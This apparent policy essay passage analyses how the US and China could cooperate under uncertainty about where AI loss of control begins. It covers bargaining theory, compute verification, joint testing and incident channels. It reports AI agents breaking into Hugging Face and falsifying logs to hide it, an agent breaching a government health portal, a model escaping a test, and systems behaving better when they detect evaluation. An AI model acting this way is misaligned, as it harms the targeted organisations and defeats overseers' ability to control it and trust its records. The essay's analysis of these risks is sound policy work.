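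Schelling was interested in the slope because one side can use it to pressure the other. A threat to tip over a shared boat is no more believable than a roped climber's threat to jump, but someone can make the danger real by rocking the boat. The other person may then give way to make the rocking stop. Likewise, a state that saw its rival feared an unknown threshold could keep advancing and demand concessions in return for stopping. Admitting uncertainty could therefore weaken a cautious state's bargaining position, particularly if its rival was just as unsure but hid its fear.

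If both states admit their doubt, each must still worry that the other will go ahead anyway. Schelling examines this problem with an armed householder and an armed burglar who would both prefer that nobody shoots. Each gets 1 if nobody shoots, 0.5 for shooting first, −0.5 for being shot and 0 if both shoot. Each does better to wait unless the chance that the other will shoot without good reason is above 50 percent. If both know these chances and both chances are below 50 percent, each one's fear of the other's fear makes no difference. If either chance is above 50 percent, both shoot.

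Fear can build on itself if people react nervously instead of calculating, and an automatic warning system can have the same effect. A state that fears a surprise attack may set its system to respond to weaker signs, which makes false alarms more likely and gives its rival more reason to be afraid. A government watching for signs of a rival's sudden AI advance could make the same mistake by treating every large new data centre as a reason to drop its own limits. Knowing that the rival is also unsure about the threshold would help only if it made the government slower to react.

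### From paying for safety to holding back

Barrett and Dannenberg's players had to pay to prevent a disaster, while two AI powers have to refrain from causing one. The incentives can still be the same, because a state that forgoes an advance gives up its benefits, just as a player who contributes gives up money. Cutting emissions also requires a country to refrain from doing something.

Experiments in which people must limit what they take from a common resource are a closer match to AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that people take too much when they don't know how much the resource can bear. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports that the less sure people are about the size of a resource, the more likely they are to overestimate it and take too much. One explanation is that people associate a wider range of possible sizes with a higher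 average. A government that made this mistake would raise its best estimate of the danger threshold just because it was unsure. The argument that doubt favours restraint would then fail, since it assumes that the best estimate stays the same.

In the chip game, a player who contributes nothing still benefits from whatever protection the others' contributions provide. If the danger from AI depends on the most capable system, a state that advances gets no such protection from its rival's restraint. A state that goes to 95 faces the full danger of a system at 95, even if its rival stays at 50. For the same reason, neither state can offset the other's advance by being extra careful.

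Having few rivals makes mutual caution easier to support, because each bears a larger share of the harm it causes. With two states that share is half, and in a group of ten it is a tenth. In the stepwise example, two states have conflicting interests when the range is between 55 and 105 points wide. If ten states would each lose 10G from a crossing, the conflict would extend up to 505 points.

Barrett also finds that treaties work better among a few countries. With up to three, a treaty can prevent a catastrophe at a known threshold even when the loss is too small to make each country do its share without one. If one of only two members leaves, the other has no partner left and makes smaller cuts, so the first loses by leaving. The same reasoning should apply when the threshold is unknown. But Barrett assumes, following international custom, that countries obey a treaty for as long as they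 belong to it. Rivals who can hide their training runs can't assume this about each other.

The size of the loss matters more than any of these differences. The students could lose only €15, and their dividing line depends on that figure. If they had stood to lose at least €95, the theory predicts that they could have cooperated even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In the stepwise example, a state has no reason to leave 50 if it considers crossing the threshold at least 19 times as bad as one safe step is good. The case against shared uncertainty is therefore strongest for states that see loss of control as a serious but limited accident, and weaker for those that expect something close to extinction, at least while the rival also holds back.

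The economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued that under some assumptions the possible loss is so great that avoiding it is worth any sacrifice. Barrett, who doesn't adopt those assumptions, notes that every country would then want to act whether or not the others did. A government that adopted them would have to give up every advance with any chance of ending in disaster, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any sign of accepting that.

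For most governments, then, doubt about the threshold is a better reason to refuse a large leap than to refuse the next small step. To stop at a particular step, two states could agree on their own limit and a penalty for crossing it. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine set to go off at a known concentration of greenhouse gases would get countries to cooperate. His serious example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. The loss of trade is certain, so countries want to join as long as they expect others to.

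A limit achieves less without a penalty. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell explain that the Paris Agreement has two temperature limits, 1.5°C and 2°C, because of deep uncertainty about where danger begins. Governments had already agreed on 2°C at Copenhagen in 2009, but the cuts they then pledged were too small to meet it, as Barrett and Dannenberg observe.

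In the stepwise example, the whole advance from 50 to 95 is worth 2.25G to a state whose rival stays put. A certain penalty larger than that would keep the state at 50, even though a 45 percent chance of losing 10G did not. If the rival detected only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4.5G.

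## Which disagreements evidence can narrow

A penalty deters a state only if the rival can find out what the state's systems can do. Outsiders can check those capabilities more easily than they can check where the danger threshold lies. Confidence is even harder to change, because a government that is sure of its view can often explain away new evidence.

### What outsiders can learn about a rival's position

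The easiest evidence to get comes from models that anyone can download, because a government can test them without trusting the developer, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4. China can't do the same with the leading American models, because their developers don't release them for download. The US government can also cut off other access to these models. In 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank.

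The United States could also lose its most reliable evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do, which comes from China's open models. Some experts took Xi's remarks this summer about keeping AI "secure and controllable" as a sign that China might restrict those models if security problems arose, though doing so might reduce misuse.

A released model shows only the minimum a laboratory can do. To learn about systems still in development, outsiders have to look at the machines. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in the Chinese standard, would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 43 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone watching power lines and cooling equipment. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would be harder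 to spot, and if a better algorithm needed only a tenth of the calculations, one of those sites would be enough.

American export policy may be making China's chips harder to count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can still buy under licence, as it tries to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese customers' access to rented computing power abroad. These limits may slow China down, but chips made and used inside China don't leave American officials the records that licences and rental contracts do.

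Inspectors on site could compare the number of chips with the logs of what the chips had done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of the chips described above and its logs account for 90 percent of their working time. The missing 10 percent equals the work of 10,000 chips, which could finish a hidden run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 290 days. Inspectors who came every six months would find the gap before the run finished, but annual visits could come too late.

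To find out what an unreleased system can do, inspectors would also have to test it, preferably on the owner's premises so that they couldn't copy it. The owner might show them a weaker system and hide the best one. The logs would help inspectors detect this too, because training the better system must have used computing time somewhere.

Each side would have to let in people and equipment that it distrusts. Xiao Qian (2026) describes existing distrust on both sides in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned Claude from internal use. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Either government would probably fear a backdoor in a monitoring device that its rival had installed in a data centre.

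### Testing for the threshold together

Officials on both sides have suggested cooperating on tests. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Center for American Progress quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

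If danger rises gradually, such tests could move a state's estimate of the threshold. On the earlier curve, most of the rise in risk lies within 15 points of a midpoint. Suppose a state thinks the midpoint is equally likely to be at 100 or 120. A system at 80 would fail 9.1 percent of trials if the midpoint is 100 and 0.4 percent if it is 120. If the two countries ran 50 independent trials and saw no failures, the state should lower its probability for the midpoint of 100 from 50 to 1 percent. If the first trial failed instead, the state should raise that probability from 50 to 96 percent.

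However, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that some systems behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose the system recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. After 50 clean trials, the state should still give the midpoint of 100 a 39 percent chance. A failure in the first trial would count as much as before, because recognising tests makes failures rarer by the same factor in both cases. Rivals therefore have good reason to take a failure in a joint test more seriously than a pass.

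A government's rules for releasing models are also evidence of where it sees danger, since officials must decide which test results should stop a release. The Center for American Progress describes the voluntary American scheme as a secret licensing system in practice, so Beijing can't see which results worry Washington. Outside auditors may reveal more about the companies, and an Illinois law requires independent audits of the most advanced developers from January 2028. Chinese officials might find an auditor more credible than the US government, though probably not if they thought Washington controlled it.

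### A common scale of warnings

The Institute for Security and Technology borrows a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts list the signs of a coming threat and then track which of them have appeared. It proposes seven signs for loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that the operators did not intend
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
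- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

The institute finds evidence of all seven in experiments or real use. It then grades how far the signs have spread.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
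| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | A fundamental failure of control that corrections can't fix, with large-scale harm |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard the scale would be to apply. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the site during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their actions, according to a Reuters account cited by Voice of America. The attack began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it hit a real company, which suggests level 2. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which could suggest the repeated pattern of level 3. An official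 who counted the break-in, the false logs and the secrecy as separate signs might argue for level 4, while another might reply that level 4 requires widespread incidents.

Even so, two governments that disagreed about the level would disagree partly about facts they could check, such as whether the agents had falsified logs and whether the operators could stop them. Liu Chong's proposal for a graded response would need such a scale.

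The scale alone can't locate the danger threshold, because it describes what has already gone wrong and the threshold concerns what a more capable system would do. The two states would also have to record how capable each system was. If level 2 incidents involved systems with a capability of 70 and level 3 incidents involved systems at 80, a government that put the threshold at 160 would have to explain why incidents had started so far below it and were becoming more severe as capability rose.

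### What an accident teaches a confident government

Helen Toner, who heads CSET, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like. In the passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, she argues that the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed and how it is responding.

The same evidence may confirm what Chinese officials already believe. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably fears an American laboratory that rushes out a model under commercial pressure more than it fears China's own laboratories. Before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV attacked Anthropic and asked whether the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict its models. Zhong Yan's commentary on the Hugging Face attack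 made a similar argument.

Two governments can reason correctly from the same attack and still reach very different estimates of the chance that the danger threshold is close. Suppose both start at 20 percent, and both think an attack like this one is 80 percent likely within a year if the threshold is close. If the threshold is far away, the first government puts the chance of such an attack at only 10 percent because it considers OpenAI careful, while the second puts it at 60 percent because it considers OpenAI careless. After the attack, the first should raise its estimate that the threshold is close from 20 to 67 percent, while the second should raise it only to 25 percent.

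The second government would find it harder to explain away a second accident if it happened at a developer it had considered careful. Using the first government's figures for a careful developer, it should raise its estimate from 25 to 73 percent. Beijing could therefore learn more from the Chinese model Kimi K3's escape from the confines of a British test than from another American failure. A state may learn the most from its own accidents, but it also has the strongest reasons to hide those from its rival.

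People could also interpret the aftermath of the attack in different ways. OpenAI paused training, as did Anthropic, which disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. Both largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A confident government could conclude that the problem was fixable, while a worried one could conclude that the companies couldn't risk a long pause. Xiao writes that an open Chinese model from the developer Z.ai helped contain the attack, and sees this as a reason for the two countries to cooperate. Others might see it as evidence that Chinese AI is safer.

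Governments could test their confidence more directly by writing down forecasts before a series of joint tests. Suppose a government lists ten surprising results, gives each a 1 percent chance, and three of them happen. If its forecasts were sound and the results independent, that would happen in only about one series in 9,000. The two sides could exchange sealed forecasts beforehand and open them afterwards, so that neither could quietly revise its own. Poor forecasts would be a reason to widen the estimated range for the threshold, though they wouldn't show where in that range it lies. Officials may not welcome a record of their mistakes, especially one a rival can read.

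### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, which their governments had last held in May 2024. China's Commerce Ministry says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the new dialogue as part of their trade consultations, and that the two sides had held a first session by late September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

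After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side, and they differ mainly in what they call the technology. There is less evidence for the later items.

| Item | Who has announced it | Estimate it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Threshold and confidence, if officials compare their estimates |
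| Incident channel | Both governments, September | Threshold; also position, if an alert reveals an unknown system |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation, 10 November | Threshold; also position, if they share results |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | None until they have content |

The incident channel could supply the most useful evidence about the threshold, depending largely on what triggers an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face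 attack would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low trigger would give both governments more early evidence than a high one, which would mostly produce alerts about disasters they could see for themselves.

Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. As of 17 November, public statements had not made clear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

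The dialogue could give each side evidence about the other's position, which tests can't. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That belief about China could be enough to keep the United States racing. The Center for American Progress proposes that American officials ask whether China is open to slowing down. The answer might be insincere, but it would give the two sides something specific to verify. If the officials also compared how wide their ranges for the threshold were, each side would learn whether the other shared its uncertainty.

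Bessent and He Lifeng may not be the best people for that conversation. Xiao points out that companies, universities and safety researchers have much of the knowledge about these risks, while governments have the authority to act on it. Without technical staff, Bessent and He could agree on a channel but would struggle to compare threshold estimates.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November added little that either side could use as evidence. According to the Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the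 talks included this. Such a rule governs how armed forces use systems that still obey them, so neither side can learn much from it about when a system would stop obeying.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of what the joint guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply them. A guardrail that named a test result at which both countries must stop would show much about where each saw danger. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said at the same briefing, "Whoever wins SI wins". In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

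### How disclosure can backfire

A government that gets accurate evidence about its lead over a rival can become more hostile. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials and companies learned that China was closer behind than many had thought. In Xiao's account, people in Washington then argued over whether Chinese firms had trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, while Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards. Sanctions are different from cutting corners on safety, which is how some models of revealed capabilities predict close rivals will respond.

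An agreed limit can turn into a target. Suppose two states have systems at 70, put the threshold at 100 with a spread of 20, and use the cut-off of 9.1 percent. Each would stop at about 73 on its own. If they negotiate a limit of 90 and treat everything below it as safe, the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 6.7 percent at their present level to 31 percent at the limit. A lower limit would prevent this, but both states could still wait just below it with their data centres ready, and either could then break the agreement and advance before the other had time to respond.

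Something similar could happen with the warning scale. If two states agree to halt development at level 4, a developer with a borderline incident has a strong reason to report it as level 3.

Safety talks can also serve as cover for intelligence gathering, and some Americans recommend them partly for that reason. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read such remarks, which gives them a reason to send delegates who know little. The talks would then be less useful for informing any of the three estimates.

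Sharing safety research carries a smaller risk of this kind. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their work on controlling AI. It suggests that the United States might gain even if only it published, because Chinese systems would be less likely to escape. But better control also makes a powerful system more useful, so a rival that had held back because it couldn't control its next system might now build it. The think tank also proposes giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, but a detailed account of how the agents got in could help someone else do the same.

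Xiao warns that when two governments distrust each other, one may mistake the other's technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick incident alert could prevent that, but a state that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. An honest alert may also reveal that a secret system exists and roughly what it can do. Triolo expects the alert channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. States could protect it by limiting alerts to what the other side needs to defend itself, such as which networks the AI agents have entered and how to shut them out.
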